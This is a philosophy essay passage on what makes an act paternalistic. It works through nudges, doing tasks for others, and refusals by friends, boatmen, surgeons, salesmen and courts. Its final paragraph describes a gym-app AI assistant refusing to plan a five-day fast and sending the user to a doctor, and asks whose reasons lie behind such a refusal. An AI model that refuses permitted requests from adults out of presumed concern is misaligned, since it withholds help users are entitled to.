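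His definition handles the subway case well, because the stranger has decided where to go and the person who directs her doesn't replace that decision. The cafeteria case is harder. Hausman imagines a "choice architect", Caroline, who puts the chocolate cake near the back, and a customer, Mortimer, who has just lost his job and may really need some. Caroline has decided that people should eat more fruit, and what Mortimer eats is his business. If she aims to have her view prevail over his, the display is paternalistic. But he can still walk to the back and take the cake, and then his view prevails.

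Caroline has the most influence over customers who take whatever is in front of them. She arguably chooses for them, though they would do the same with any arrangement of the food. Sunstein and Thaler stress that the food has to go somewhere. Dworkin asks whether customers would choose more autonomously if the manager had placed everything at random and happened to produce the same display. It is hard to see how they would. If the display is paternalistic only when Caroline designed it for the customers' health, the classification depends mostly on the aim behind the act, as it did when Malcolm bought the cigarettes.

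Hausman says his definition also covers removing barriers, which may make it too broad. Suppose a council shortens the form for free school meals because parents keep giving up halfway. This helps them do what they were already trying to do, so it is more like giving directions than moving the cake.

Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires interference. He finds nothing corresponding to it in Sunstein and Thaler's account, so he doesn't count nudges as paternalistic in general. But he suggests that a nudge may limit B's autonomy if it influences her choice in a way that she would reject, and that would stop working on her, if she were aware of it. This would presumably let an interference account include subliminal messages that people would resent and resist. The test can also give different results for the same nudge. If two customers learned why Caroline had put the fruit at eye level,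 one might reject the influence and choose cake while the other still took an apple, so Caroline would have limited only the first customer's autonomy. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default option worked just as well when people knew that somebody had chosen it for its effect. By Dworkin's test, a default that people would accept with full knowledge doesn't limit their autonomy.

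On Quong's account, whether a nudge is paternalistic depends on how A expects it to work. An employer who automatically enrols workers in a pension because he thinks they would never get round to it themselves acts on a low opinion of their willpower. It probably makes no difference that he would never get round to it either. But Sunstein also counts reminders, satellite navigation and the disclosure of interest rates as nudges, and someone who provides these may assume only that people lack information. So Quong has no reason to classify all nudges alike.

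Asking the public might not settle which nudges are paternalistic. Dworkin reports experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum, who found that people's views on whether a nudge was manipulative varied with whether it served their own politics. If people use "paternalistic" in the same way, their answers would reflect which nudges they like more than what the word means.

### Doing a task for someone

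Walter's tax return is due on Friday, and his daughter Nell could do it in an hour. If she fills it in while he is out, because she is doing her own and knows he finds it tedious, she is giving him unrequested help. Suppose instead that he has declined her help, telling her to leave the return because he plans to do it on Thursday, and she does it anyway so that he can spend Thursday in the garden. Or suppose she finds him halfway through the form, decides he is making a mess of it, and takes the laptop away to finish it herself.

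On Dworkin's interference account, the unrequested favour is probably not paternalistic. Walter has lost the chance to fill in a form, but he would gladly give that up, and if Nell often does him such favours, she can reasonably assume his tacit consent. If he has told her to leave it, she can't assume consent. She has also prevented him from doing something he had decided to do, for his own good, so all three of Dworkin's conditions seem to hold. They also hold when she takes the laptop, unless she does it to avoid having to pay the fine herself.

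Shiffrin's substitution account gives similar answers, though the favour is less straightforward. Shiffrin requires A to think her own judgment or agency superior "in some respect", and Nell does think she is quicker at forms. That can't be enough, or it would be paternalistic to divide up housework according to who is better at each task. The better answer is that Walter would have been glad to hand the job over, so Nell hasn't put her agency where it doesn't belong. If she does the job after he has declined, she overrules him about how to spend his own Thursday. Taking the laptop because he is doing the job badly is close to a central case of paternalism on Shiffrin's account. Like the interrupted question at the conference, it would count even if Nell did it only because she couldn't bear to watch.

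Quong's judgmental account separates the cases differently. The favour isn't paternalistic, because Nell doesn't have a low opinion of Walter. But she may not have a low opinion of him when she ignores his refusal either, and then his account has the same problem as in the case of the sister who paid the surgeon.

Quong's account also doesn't cover every case in which A takes over because B would do the job badly. If Nell takes over because Walter's hands are shaking, her judgment is only about his body. If he hasn't heard that the rules changed in April, he lacks information. If he is just bad at tax returns, it isn't clear that he lacks practical reasoning, since many shrewd people pay an accountant. Her act clearly counts as paternalistic on this account only if she thinks, for example, that he is too muddled or too proud to see that he needs help.

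On Fox's concern account, Nell acts paternalistically when she takes over a decision that would ordinarily be Walter's, for his good and out of love for him. Ignoring his refusal is therefore paternalistic. So is taking the laptop, at least if Fox doesn't also require a belief that Walter lacks some capacity. Whether the favour is paternalistic depends on how much there is to decide. A tax return mostly requires facts, so Nell can complete it out of love without making any decision that Walter would have wanted to make.

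Suppose Walter's wife has died, and his daughter Nell writes the eulogy for him while he is out. She thinks he writes beautifully and wants only to spare him a painful evening. He hasn't told her not to, and he can still throw hers away and write his own. Quong's account gives no reason to call this paternalistic, and an interference account gives little. Shiffrin could say that the decision about what to say was Walter's, but her account also requires Nell to believe that she could do it better than him in some respect. Fox's restated account doesn't require that belief. It can count the act as paternalistic because Nell took over something that was her father's to do, out of love and because she thought it would be good for him not to have to do it.

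## Refusing to help, to sell or to provide a service

Nell wrote a eulogy that her father hadn't asked for, whereas in Shiffrin's shelves case a man asks a friend for help and doesn't get it. The man, here called Owen, wants some shelves by the weekend. His friend, Marta, has a free afternoon and is good with a saw, but she refuses because she thinks he ought to learn carpentry and never will unless somebody pushes him.

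As Begon explains the case, Marta's refusal would not be paternalistic if she had turned Owen down because helping was inconvenient, even though he would be left with the same planks on his floor and the same freedom to pay a joiner, ask somebody else or teach himself. Her belief that carpentry would be good for him is not enough to make it paternalistic either. If she told him so but offered to help if he would still rather just have the shelves, she would be giving him advice and leaving the decision to him. Shiffrin objects because Marta uses her refusal to make him learn, since she doesn't trust him to learn otherwise.

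### The argument from entitlement

Many people will think that this can't be paternalism, because the afternoon was Marta's to spend as she liked. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. A may refuse B anything that A doesn't owe B.
2. Such a refusal takes away nothing that B was entitled to.
3. A interferes with B only by taking away something that B was entitled to.
4. A acts paternalistically towards B only by interfering with B.

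It follows that A never acts paternalistically by refusing B something that A doesn't owe. Groll suspects Feinberg would take a similar view of Rob, who hides the keys to his own car to keep Fatima away from a loud concert. On that view, Rob doesn't limit Fatima's liberty, so he isn't interfering with her, and his act is neither problematic nor paternalistic.

A may refuse most favours because A doesn't owe them, but some reasons for refusing are still wrong. A shopkeeper who needn't hire anybody still shouldn't turn an applicant away because of her religion. And anyone who wants a neutral definition of paternalism will say that Marta's refusal could be paternalistic whether or not she was allowed to refuse.

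The claim that B loses nothing he was entitled to is true of Marta's afternoon, but Owen might have some other entitlement, such as the right over his own good that Groll ascribes to competent adults. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, thinks Groll has picked the wrong right. She imagines that Amy buys a colleague, Sam, a book for his birthday because he has told her he enjoys reading. Amy acts for Sam's good, and it is hard to say that he has waived a right against this, since they only work together. Even when we are justified in infringing somebody's right, we usually owe them an apology or something similar, but Amy has nothing to apologise for. It would be different if Sam had said he disliked reading and didn't want a book, and Amy gave him one anyway to convert him.

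Sheintul concludes that if paternalism infringes any particular right, it is a right against other people taking over decisions that are ours to make, though she doesn't commit herself on whether we have this right. On this view, if Rob wrongs Fatima, he does so by taking over a decision about her hearing. But Fatima would be just as stranded if Rob had driven to his mother's that evening, and nobody would say that he had then taken over that decision. Whether he takes it over seems to depend on why he keeps the car from her. So Sheintul's right would have to include a right not to be refused things for certain reasons, and a defender of the entitlement argument can reasonably doubt that we have such a right.

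It is also unclear whether A can interfere with B without taking away something B was entitled to. Dworkin's definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers omissions as well as acts, but an omission must still interfere with B's liberty or autonomy. The only omission among Dworkin's clear cases is withholding information that B has a right to have. If other omissions have to resemble this one, they count only when A owed B the thing withheld, and Marta's refusal would not count because she owed Owen nothing.

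Supporters of the interference account have good reason not to count failing to help as interference. *Sex, Love, and Paternalism* (Birks 2021) describes someone who watches a woman hunt for her melatonin gummies and doesn't tell her where they are, because he thinks they are bad for her. This is plausibly paternalistic, but it doesn't seem to interfere with her autonomy. It would count as interference if failing to help someone get what she wants were enough, since she wants the gummies and won't find them unless he speaks. But everybody has many desires that other people could help to satisfy, so on that view we are interfering with almost everyone almost all the time.

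The entitlement condition avoids this result, but it also excludes cases that Dworkin once accepted as paternalistic. In *Paternalism: Some Second Thoughts* (1988), his examples include a parent whose will makes a child wait until thirty to inherit, and a professor who won't recommend a doctoral student to a certain university because the student would be "out of his league". Dworkin says that on standard views of liberty, neither restricts anyone's liberty. Groll quotes a passage from the same book that describes paternalism as trying to substitute one person's judgment for another's, for the other's benefit. This description is closer to Shiffrin's definition than to the one Dworkin gives in the encyclopedia.

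Someone who prefers the encyclopedia's definition could say that the professor interferes with the student's autonomy, because he decides where the student will not make his career. But this argument has the same problem as in the case of the £50 loan, since the student's prospects would be no better if the professor refused in order to save his recommendation for a stronger student.

Quong and Shiffrin can accept everything in the argument except its last premise, that paternalism requires interference. They also avoid counting every failure to help as paternalistic. Marta doesn't build shelves for strangers either, but Owen is the only person she holds back from helping because she distrusts him and is acting for his own good.

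Shiffrin doesn't think that having no right to help is enough to make a refusal non-paternalistic. When she defends courts that refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts, she does argue, as Begon reports, that the parties have no right to the state's unqualified help. But she adds that the state may refuse because it doesn't want to be involved in exploitation, not because it distrusts the exploited party. She wouldn't have needed to add this if the lack of a right were enough.

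Groll objects that it begs the question to say that Rob can't be acting paternalistically because he violates no right. This is fair, but it would equally beg the question to reply that interference can't be necessary because Rob is obviously acting paternalistically. Owen's reaction to Marta may be better evidence. He will be disappointed if she tells him she is tired, but he may well be angry if she tells him her real reason, even though he has lost just as much in both cases. A supporter of the interference account can say that Owen is angry about what she thinks of him and not about what she did. But he may have known for years that she thinks he needs pushing, and minded only when she acted on it.

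### When refusing is also interfering

On an interference account, whether a refusal is paternalistic can depend on what other options the person has. Suppose an old woman wants to cross to an island to see her sister, and a boatman won't take her because he thinks the trip will exhaust her and that she is too stubborn to admit it. If other boats are available, she can still cross, so the account gives no reason to call him paternalistic.

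But if his licence requires him to carry anyone who pays, he owes her the crossing, and by refusing he takes away something she was entitled to. In that case the entitlement argument doesn't apply to him, nor does it apply to anyone else with a professional duty to provide what B asks for.

If the boatman has no duty to carry her but owns the only boat, many people will still be inclined to say that he interferes with her by refusing. It isn't obvious why, since she would be no better off if he had become a farmer and never bought a boat. If we measure her liberty by what she is entitled to, his monopoly matters only if it gives him a duty to carry her, and one could argue that it does. If we measure it by the options open to her, he has removed one. But a boatman who takes the day off also removes that option, and the only reason we don't call him a paternalist is that he isn't acting for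 her own good.

She might also depend on him in particular. Perhaps she sold her own boat last year because he said she could always use his. His refusal then leaves her worse off than if he had never offered. That is close to taking something away from her, even if he never quite promised.

He interferes most clearly if he rings the other boatmen and falsely tells them she is drunk. She has no right to a place in their boats, but she is surely entitled to make her own arrangements with them without his spoiling them by lying. If he tells them only that she is eighty-six and tires easily, which is true, it is less clear that he interferes, because they can make up their own minds.

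On Quong's account, these differences don't affect whether the boatman acts paternalistically. In every version he is trying to spare her the trip because he thinks she is too stubborn to judge it properly. Birks argues similarly that if disrespectful motives make paternalism wrong, it doesn't matter whether someone acts or merely declines to act. A doctor who saves a patient's life against his will substitutes his own judgment for the patient's. Birks sees no reason to think that someone who refuses to tell a woman where her suicide pills are does this to a lesser degree.

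The differences do affect how serious the refusal is. If there are a dozen boats at the quay, the boatman delays the woman by five minutes and irritates her. If his is the only boat, she may miss a last visit to her sister. Quong can call both refusals paternalistic without claiming that she has an equally strong complaint in each case, just as two statements can both be lies even if one loses the listener a bus fare and the other a house.

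The other boats can also affect the classification indirectly, because they limit what the boatman could be trying to do. He can hardly hope to keep the woman at home by refusing when he can see that somebody else will take her. If he refuses anyway, he may just not want to be the one who exhausts her. So the fact that a refusal could work is some evidence that it is paternalistic.

### Doctors who won't sterilise young adults

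Some doctors decline to sterilise young adults who have no children, because they expect them to regret it. Suppose a woman of twenty-six has never wanted children and asks a surgeon to sterilise her. She knows that the operation is meant to be permanent. The surgeon tells her to come back when she is thirty-five. (He isn't worried that she will sue him, and he has no moral objection to the operation.)

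On an interference account, much depends on what he owes her. If his hospital offers the operation to any adult who asks, or if he would perform it on a mother of three, she can plausibly say that he is withholding something she is entitled to on the same terms as his other patients. This is harder to claim if he is one of many private surgeons in a large city. He is more like the man with the only boat if he is the only surgeon in the region, and more like the man who rings the other boatmen if she needs his referral to see another surgeon and he won't write it.

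On Quong's account, whether the refusal is paternalistic depends on the surgeon's reason for it, and his expectation of regret could mean several things. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one in five women who have the operation at her age later wish they hadn't. The surgeon can believe this without thinking that she reasons badly, because people can regret a good decision. He can also tell her the figure, and if she accepts those odds, he needs a further reason for refusing.

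He might think that at twenty-six she can't imagine what she will want at forty. That is a negative judgment about her practical reasoning, so Quong's account would count his refusal as paternalistic. Or he might think that she reasons perfectly well, but that a one-in-five chance of lasting grief is too great a risk, whatever she says. In that case he resembles the sister who paid for her brother's heart operation, and Quong's account doesn't obviously cover him. Shiffrin's account does if he thinks he judges the risk better than she does, because whether to have children is clearly her own decision.

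Groll's account is harder to apply, because he developed it mainly for patients who refuse treatment. Bob's refusal of a feeding tube is supposed to settle the matter, but a patient's demand for antibiotics to treat a cold doesn't. If his doctor declines because the drug won't help and may upset his stomach, few people would call her paternalistic. Yet she is trying to do him good, and his will isn't structurally decisive for her, so her refusal seems to meet Groll's definition.

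Groll's later remarks about relationships suggest a way to resolve this. He discusses a professor who makes his students hand in drafts of their papers for their own good, though they would rather not. Groll denies that this is paternalistic, because students authorise a professor to organise the course partly with their good in mind. Similarly, the man with the cold has gone to a doctor for her opinion about what various drugs will do to him. The woman of twenty-six has gone to the surgeon for his skill and for his opinion about the anaesthetic and the risk of infection, but hardly for his opinion about whether she will want to be a mother. On this view, the surgeon would not be paternalistic if he refused because she had a dangerous reaction to anaesthetics, but he is if he refuses because he expects her to change her mind about children.

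A surgeon who asks a woman of twenty-six to think about an operation for a month, and then operates, does something much milder than one who makes her wait until she is thirty-five. Like a soft paternalist, the first surgeon can say that he is only checking that the choice is really hers. A nine-year wait can't be defended this way. She may well have changed her mind by thirty-five, but that wouldn't show that she hadn't meant what she said at twenty-six.

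### Sellers who turn customers away

A salesman's duty to his customers is less clear. Ebejer and Morden (1988), in *Paternalism in the Marketplace*, note that buyers consult salesmen as experts because products have become more complex. They propose a professional ethic of "limited paternalism", which requires a salesman to be "his buyer's keeper". Under this ethic, he should serve his customers' interests by identifying their needs and disclosing all relevant information, so that both sides gain from the sale.

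On most definitions, very little of this is paternalism. A salesman who asks a customer what she needs and tells her what the product does has left the decision to her. Dworkin would say that the salesman hasn't interfered with her liberty or autonomy. Quong would agree that the salesman isn't acting paternalistically, at least if the salesman assumes that she will use the information sensibly. Holley (1998) argues in *Information Disclosure in Sales* that salespeople normally have a duty to tell customers enough to decide sensibly whether to buy. This duty would have little point if the salesperson made the decision for them.

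*Limited paternalism and the salesperson* (1993) bases the salesman's obligation mainly on the duty not to do harm, rather than on his superior knowledge. Customers' dependence on salespeople and trust in them shape the details of this obligation. A salesman could make up for what his customer doesn't know by telling her, but a duty not to harm her may lead him to conclude that he should sometimes refuse to sell.

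Suppose a beginner wants to buy racing skis. The salesman explains that they are stiff, hard to turn and likely to get her hurt. She says that she understands and that she likes the colour. He refuses to sell them because he thinks she is too vain to choose sensibly. Quong would call this paternalistic. An interference account gives little reason to agree, because she can buy the skis at the shop next door, and the salesman has given her all the information he owed her.

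But suppose he had avoided an argument by telling her the skis were sold out. He still wouldn't owe her any skis, but he would have lied to her for her own good, and Dworkin counts lying as a clear case of interference. Or he might say only that the skis aren't for her and refuse to explain. Then, if Holley is right, he has withheld reasons he owed her, and she might have agreed with him if she had heard them. So an interference account can sometimes count the *way* a salesman turns a customer away as paternalistic, even when he was entitled to turn her away.

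If she had asked him to pick out a pair for her, she would have authorised him to decide. He could then leave out the racing skis for her own good, and nobody would think him paternalistic. Customers who trust a salesman's expertise often want something in between, which is probably why it is hard to say in general how much he may decide for them without being paternalistic. A woman who asks "Would these be all right for me?" wants his opinion, but she may not want him to refuse to sell her the skis if he thinks they are unsuitable.

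### Is A still free to refuse?

If refusals can be paternalistic, Marta may seem to have little real freedom to refuse. She can turn Owen down because she wants to watch television, but she apparently does something objectionable if she turns him down because she cares how his life goes. It would be strange if she were free to refuse only for selfish reasons.

An example from Birks makes this worry more pressing. A man is in love with a woman who enjoys his company but doesn't love him. She has told him so repeatedly, but he keeps hoping. Eventually she stops answering his messages so that he can get on with his life. She also ignores another admirer, but only because she finds him creepy. Birks says she acts paternalistically towards the first man but not the second, because she thinks she knows better than the first man whether he should stay in touch with her. But it isn't plausible that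 she wrongs the first man, and she might even have an obligation to stop answering him.

Birks then imagines a man who thinks paternalism towards informed, competent adults is always wrong. An acquaintance is in love with him and wants to sleep with him. The man would like to as well, but he knows he will never return the feeling and that his acquaintance would be better off if he refused. He thinks refusing for that reason would be paternalistic, so he doesn't refuse. His reasoning has gone wrong somewhere, and a defender of the entitlement argument will say his mistake was to think a refusal could be paternalistic.

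Birks thinks the mistake was to assume that paternalism is always wrong. He considers an alternative, that the woman who ignores the messages isn't paternalistic because her judgment is partly about herself, and she is the best judge of whether she will ever fall in love. He replies with the case of a man who refuses to sit for a portrait because he thinks he is too unattractive to win the painter a prize. The man's judgment is about his own face, but Birks thinks it would be odd to deny that he acts paternalistically towards the painter. This seems right, at least if the painter knows what makes a good portrait. Likewise, the woman knows better than her admirer whether she will ever love him, but not necessarily whether his life would be better without her.

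One can think she is acting wrongly and still accept that she is legally and morally free to do so. Birks points out that she plausibly has a right to associate with whomever she chooses, and that people can have a right to do something wrong. Nobody may force her to answer the messages or force Marta to pick up a saw.

This only partly answers the objection. Marta has the afternoon free and no other reason to refuse, so if a paternalistic refusal were always wrong, the obvious way for her to avoid doing wrong would be to build the shelves. We can hold that her refusal is paternalistic and that she doesn't have to help only if we accept, as Birks does, that an act can be paternalistic without being wrong overall.

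We might also say that she has an alternative to helping or refusing outright. She can't choose her reasons at will, but she can tell Owen what she thinks and hear his answer. If he says that he has been meaning to learn for years and would be glad of the push, she can refuse with his consent. Or he may say that he has no interest in carpentry and just wants somewhere to put his books. She still wouldn't be obliged to help, but she would know that her refusal wasn't helping him to become a carpenter.

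Helping Owen might not even resolve his complaint. If Marta gives in and builds the shelves, sighing that he will obviously never learn to do anything for himself, he may be just as angry with her. By contrast, if the boatman's licence obliges him to carry passengers, he gives the old woman what he owes her by taking her across, however stubborn he thinks she is.

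## Paternalism, legal moralism, protection of others and self-interested refusal

The boatman might have had reasons for refusing the old woman that had nothing to do with her stamina. He might think it wicked for anybody to travel on a Sunday. He might have noticed that she has flu, and know that her sister is frail. Or he might want to be home in time for the football. She stays on the quay in every case, but he acts for her own good only if he is trying to spare her the trip. Otherwise his ground is the wrongness of what she wants to do, the harm it would do to somebody else, or his own interests. (If he thinks only that it would be wicked for *him* to work on a Sunday, he is refusing from conscience, which belongs with his own interests because it concerns his own conduct.)

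### Conduct that is simply wrong

Legal moralism is the view that the state may prohibit conduct because it is immoral, even if it harms nobody. H. L. A. Hart asked whether immorality as such ought to be a crime. *Devlin Was Right* reports that Feinberg and other contemporary liberals answer no, and that people generally take Mill and Hart to agree. It gives James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian critic of Mill, and the judge Lord Devlin as the usual names on the other side. *The Limits of Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with a passage in which Devlin denies that anyone can set theoretical limits to the state's power to legislate against immorality.

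Dworkin's entry on paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates legal moralism with dwarf tossing, a barroom contest to throw a person with dwarfism the furthest. The people thrown earn a fee and wear helmets. Someone might want to ban the contest simply because they think it is wrong to do that to a human being, without believing that it injures or corrupts the people thrown.

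France's interior minister told regional officials to ask mayors to ban dwarf-tossing contests on the ground that they were degrading (Los Angeles Times, *France's 'Flying Dwarf' Wins Court's Support*). Manuel Wackenheim, who made his living by being thrown, challenged the ban and at first won in a court at Versailles. But France's highest administrative court later sided with the mayor. So did the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which called the ban necessary to protect public order, including "considerations of human dignity" (UN News, 2002). Wackenheim answered that the real basis of human dignity is being able to work, and that jobs for people like him were scarce (IOL, *UN cuts short dwarf's war on tossing law*).

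It isn't clear that this was legal moralism, because "dignity" could mean several things here. If the officials were protecting Wackenheim's dignity for his own sake, the ban would be paternalistic under Dworkin's definition. If they feared that the contests encouraged people to mock others with dwarfism, they were protecting those others. They were legal moralists only if they thought that nobody may use a human being as a projectile, whatever the effects. Wackenheim complained that the ban was discriminatory because it applied only to people with dwarfism. The committee replied that they were the only people anyone was likely to throw, which is consistent with all three explanations.

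His remark about work is a good reply to officials who wanted to protect his own dignity, because he could reasonably claim to know better than a minister what that required. It is a weaker reply to anyone worried about other people with dwarfism, since he couldn't give up their interests for them.

The difference between legal moralism and paternalism also depends on the own-good condition, which Shiffrin drops. *A Contractarian Approach to Unconscionability* (Spector, 2006) quotes her as saying that, on her account, it would be paternalist to try to stop people from immoral conduct that affects only one another. So if the officials overruled Wackenheim and the club owner merely because their arrangement was wrong, Shiffrin can call the ban paternalistic, but Dworkin, Quong and Fox can't.

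### Protecting B's character

A moral paternalist interferes with someone to protect that person's character. Dworkin's example in the encyclopedia is the claim that prostitutes are better off if the state stops them from selling sex, even if they earn a decent living and stay healthy, because the work corrupts them. Stopping them is paternalism on his definition because the aim is to do them good, though many of them would deny that it does them good.

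Dworkin adds that A might want to make B a better person even if B's life would go no better as a result. Begon classifies this aim as legal moralism. The disagreement is partly about labels, but it also shows a difficulty in the own-good condition. Suppose a man stops his sister from cheating her customers, which would have made her rich, and he cares only about what kind of person she is becoming. If he thinks being honest is part of living well, he is acting for her good. That is much harder to say if he thinks honesty will make her life worse and wants her to be honest anyway.

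Plato believed that acting wrongly damages the wrongdoer's soul. Anyone who agrees can defend every moralist law as protecting wrongdoers from themselves, which makes legal moralism hard to distinguish from moral paternalism. Dworkin points out that there are still two possible justifications for such a law, the immorality of the act and the damage it does to the agent's character.

We might try to find out which of the two justifications a Platonist magistrate relies on by asking whether he would forbid cheating to a man whose soul is already as corrupt as a soul can be. If he would, he can't be doing it only to protect the man's character. But a magistrate who thinks an act is wrong *because* it damages the soul won't accept the example. He would say that if cheating could no longer damage this man, it would no longer be wrong for him to cheat. For that magistrate, the two justifications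 are the same, and he is a moral paternalist whenever he enforces morality.

### Restraining one person for another's good

If a state bans the manufacture of cigarettes because they harm smokers, it restrains the makers, who may not smoke themselves. The ban therefore seems to protect people other than those it restrains. Dworkin (1972) calls this *impure* paternalism. Pure paternalism restricts only the people it is meant to benefit, as when a council closes a beach to protect swimmers. Impure paternalism also restricts somebody else, as when a licensing law restrains unqualified doctors for the sake of their would-be patients.

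Dworkin counts restrictions on cigarette makers as impure paternalism because smoking requires the active cooperation of the victim, so people can avoid the harm if they choose. Someone who lives beside a factory breathes its poisonous fumes whatever she decides, and nobody calls it paternalistic to stop the factory from releasing them. This is his answer to the objection that impure paternalism isn't paternalism at all, since both restrictions stop a business from poisoning people. His answer ignores other people in the room with the smoker, who give the state an ordinary reason to restrict smoking.

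The smokers' consent matters because restraining the cigarette maker also overrules his customers, who knew the risk and wanted the cigarettes anyway. Restraining the polluter doesn't overrule any decision his neighbours have made about their own lungs. The state therefore treats the smokers paternalistically, not the maker, even though it regulates the maker and he may lose far more. Dworkin suggests that impure paternalism may need a stronger justification for this reason, since people in the maker's position lose some liberty even though the restriction isn't for their own good.

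The argument works only if the smokers consent. Dworkin assumes that they have the relevant information. If the cigarette maker has hidden his research on cancer, they haven't accepted the risk they are actually running, and stopping him is more like stopping the polluter. Conversely, a ban on pollution could look paternalistic in the rare case where a factory's fumes reached only one farmer, if he knew all about them, had willingly sold the factory the right to send them over his field, and the ban was for his sake.

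The French ban was impure paternalism if its purpose was to protect Wackenheim, because it also restrained the clubs that hired him. The Inter Gentes paper *"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* stresses that he challenged the ban himself and the club owner didn't. By contrast, people who live beside factories rarely go to court to overturn limits on pollution.

The idea that B's future self is like another person, which van Oosterum used against Cholbi, also appears in economics. An article from the Cato Institute says economists used to think that a cigarette tax should cover only the costs smokers impose on other people, and that anything more was at best paternalistic. In 2001, Jonathan Gruber and Botond Koszegi proposed also considering what the smoker's future self would prefer. The article's author replies that he shares his future self's dislike of smoking, but wants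 to act on it by his own free choice. The idea also creates a problem for classification, because nearly all the harm people do to themselves comes later, even if only seconds later for a driver without a seatbelt. If future selves were other people, almost no act would count as paternalistic.

### Contracts that a court won't enforce

Suppose a dealer clears an empty house and finds the only surviving film of a couple who have died. He traces their daughter and offers to sell it to her for £20,000, payable in instalments. He tells her no lies, and she is in no danger or hurry. She thinks about it for a month, agrees, pays two instalments and then stops paying. The dealer sues her for the rest.

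Under the unconscionability doctrine in contract law, a court can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract. Spector says the usual defence of the doctrine is paternalistic, because it appeals to protecting people from bad bargains. On Shiffrin's defence, the judge is only declining to help one party exploit the other. Shiffrin compares this with refusing to buy cigarettes for a smoker on the ground that "I should not perform substantial actions that contribute to your addiction or illness". Such a refusal concerns a person's own conduct, so she can stick to it even if she predicts that somebody else will buy the smoker more cigarettes than she would have.

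Shiffrin separates this kind of refusal from paternalism with two cases in which A and B ask C to help with a deal that C thinks is unfair to B. In the first, C believes she could help without sharing any blame, because B consents, but she refuses in order to protect B. Shiffrin calls this refusal paternalistic. In the second, C refuses because she thinks helping would make her a party to the exploitation, and Shiffrin says this refusal is not paternalistic.

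The doctrine fits this defence in one important respect, which is that the daughter can use it to resist paying, but not to recover her first two instalments or claim damages for having received the offer. These limits are what we would expect if the judge is merely declining to help. A judge who cut the price to £200 would be doing more, and Spector argues that Shiffrin's defence can't cover this, because the judge would be deciding terms that were for the parties to settle.

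His main objection to the defence is that B's consent leaves the judge with no reason to weigh against her ordinary duty to enforce contracts. He thinks that on most plausible moral theories, the terms of a contract can't be unfair if both parties gave free and informed consent. Even if the bargain is unfair, the daughter's consent may mean that only the dealer is to blame, just as C believes in the first of Shiffrin's two cases.

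The claim about fairness is doubtful. The daughter's consent may well mean that the dealer violated none of her rights, but he still took advantage of her grief to charge an outrageous price for something worthless to him. Shiffrin doesn't have to agree with C. She is only describing what C believes, so that C's sole motive is to protect B. But Spector is right that Shiffrin needs to explain when helping makes someone complicit. The postman who delivers the dealer's letters presumably isn't complicit. And unlike a friend who refuses a favour, the judge has a duty to enforce contracts, and she can't set that duty aside whenever she finds a contract distasteful.

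Cornell's *A Complainant-Oriented Approach to Unconscionability and Contract Law* suggests another explanation that doesn't rely on paternalism. On his view, someone who takes advantage of very unfair terms loses the moral standing to complain when the other party breaks them. The judge can therefore dismiss the dealer's claim because of the dealer's own behavior, without considering whether she herself would be complicit.

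Court practice is often closer to paternalism than either explanation is. Tsuruda (2025) writes in *Race, Unconscionability, and Contractual Equality* that American courts usually still look for some defect in how the parties made the contract, and that on the classical interpretation the disadvantaged party must have been unable to exercise her decision-making abilities. In 1969, for example, a federal court declined to apply the doctrine to house sales that exploited racial segregation in Chicago, partly because the Black buyers hadn't bought in "absolute need and dire shortage". Tsuruda objects that people who want to escape a discriminatory contract have to emphasise their own powerlessness. The daughter would likewise do better in court if she said that grief had clouded her mind, even if it hadn't. A judge who believed her and wanted to protect her would be acting on the kind of negative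 judgment that Quong associates with paternalism, although at her own request.

By the time of the trial, the daughter wants the court to refuse. The next buyer in her position has the most reason to object. He may want his parents' film at any price but be unable to get it on credit, because dealers know that the courts won't make him pay. He could complain that he has to go without the film so that the judge can have a clean conscience, but if she wasn't trying to do him good, that isn't a complaint about paternalism on most definitions.

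### Fear of being sued

Suppose an experienced rider wants to take a horse out alone and offers to accept all the risks in writing. The owner of the riding school refuses because he fears she will fall and sue him. He may think she is an excellent judge of what she can manage. He is protecting his business, so his refusal is not paternalistic under any definition that requires him to act for her good.

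But the rider might fairly ask why her signature doesn't reassure him. Suppose a safety statute requires an instructor to accompany every rider, and the courts won't let a school that breaks it argue in its defence that the customer knowingly accepted the risk. Dworkin's 1972 paper lists such rules among paternalistic interferences. If the legislature made the rule to protect riders from their own rashness, it acted paternalistically towards her, and the owner is only responding to the rule. If no such rule exists and her signature would protect him completely, his talk of lawsuits may be an excuse, and his real reason for refusing may be her safety.

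### Would A still refuse?

The rider could test the owner's explanation by asking whether he would still refuse if her good were not at stake, and whether he would refuse if it were the only thing at stake.

A landlady might refuse to sell a sixth whisky to Des, a regular with a bad liver, when she could also lose her licence for serving a drunk. If she would refuse him in the pub even if his liver were sound, but would pour him the whisky at a party in her own house, where she has no licence to worry about, she is protecting her licence. If she would risk the licence to serve a man with a sound liver, but would refuse Des anywhere, she is acting for his good.

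If she would refuse in both situations, either reason is enough for her, and the test can't show which one she is acting on tonight. If she would refuse in neither, she needs both reasons, and it is most accurate to say that she is acting partly for his good.

Even clear answers don't settle every case. If she refuses for Des's good but doesn't doubt his judgment or willpower, her refusal may still not be paternalistic on Quong's account. The park ranger who stops a climber for her husband's sake would stop her even if her own good were not at stake, yet Shiffrin calls the ranger paternalistic.

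The test is least reliable when someone refuses on grounds of conscience. Shiffrin's example is a woman who won't buy cigarettes for a smoker. She would have no objection if cigarettes were harmless, so the first question makes her look like a paternalist. But she considers his health only because the harm to it would make it wrong for *her* to buy them. The second question helps a little, because we can ask whether she would hide cigarettes he had bought himself. If she wouldn't, concern for his good isn't enough to make her interfere when she has no part in harming him.

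It may be more useful to ask whether she would still refuse if she knew that refusing would do him no good. If she wants to keep him from smoking, she has little reason to refuse when a neighbour is already going to the shop for him, unless she hopes to shame him. But she has the same reason as before if she is just unwilling to buy the cigarettes herself.

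## Whose reasons count when an AI assistant refuses

Ines asks the assistant in her gym's app to plan a five-day fast. It replies that long fasts can be dangerous, that it can't help with one, and that she should talk to a doctor. If a trainer at the gym had told her this, she could have tried to find out whether he was worried about her or about a lawsuit. She could ask the app the same question, but it isn't clear that the answer would reveal anyone's reasons.

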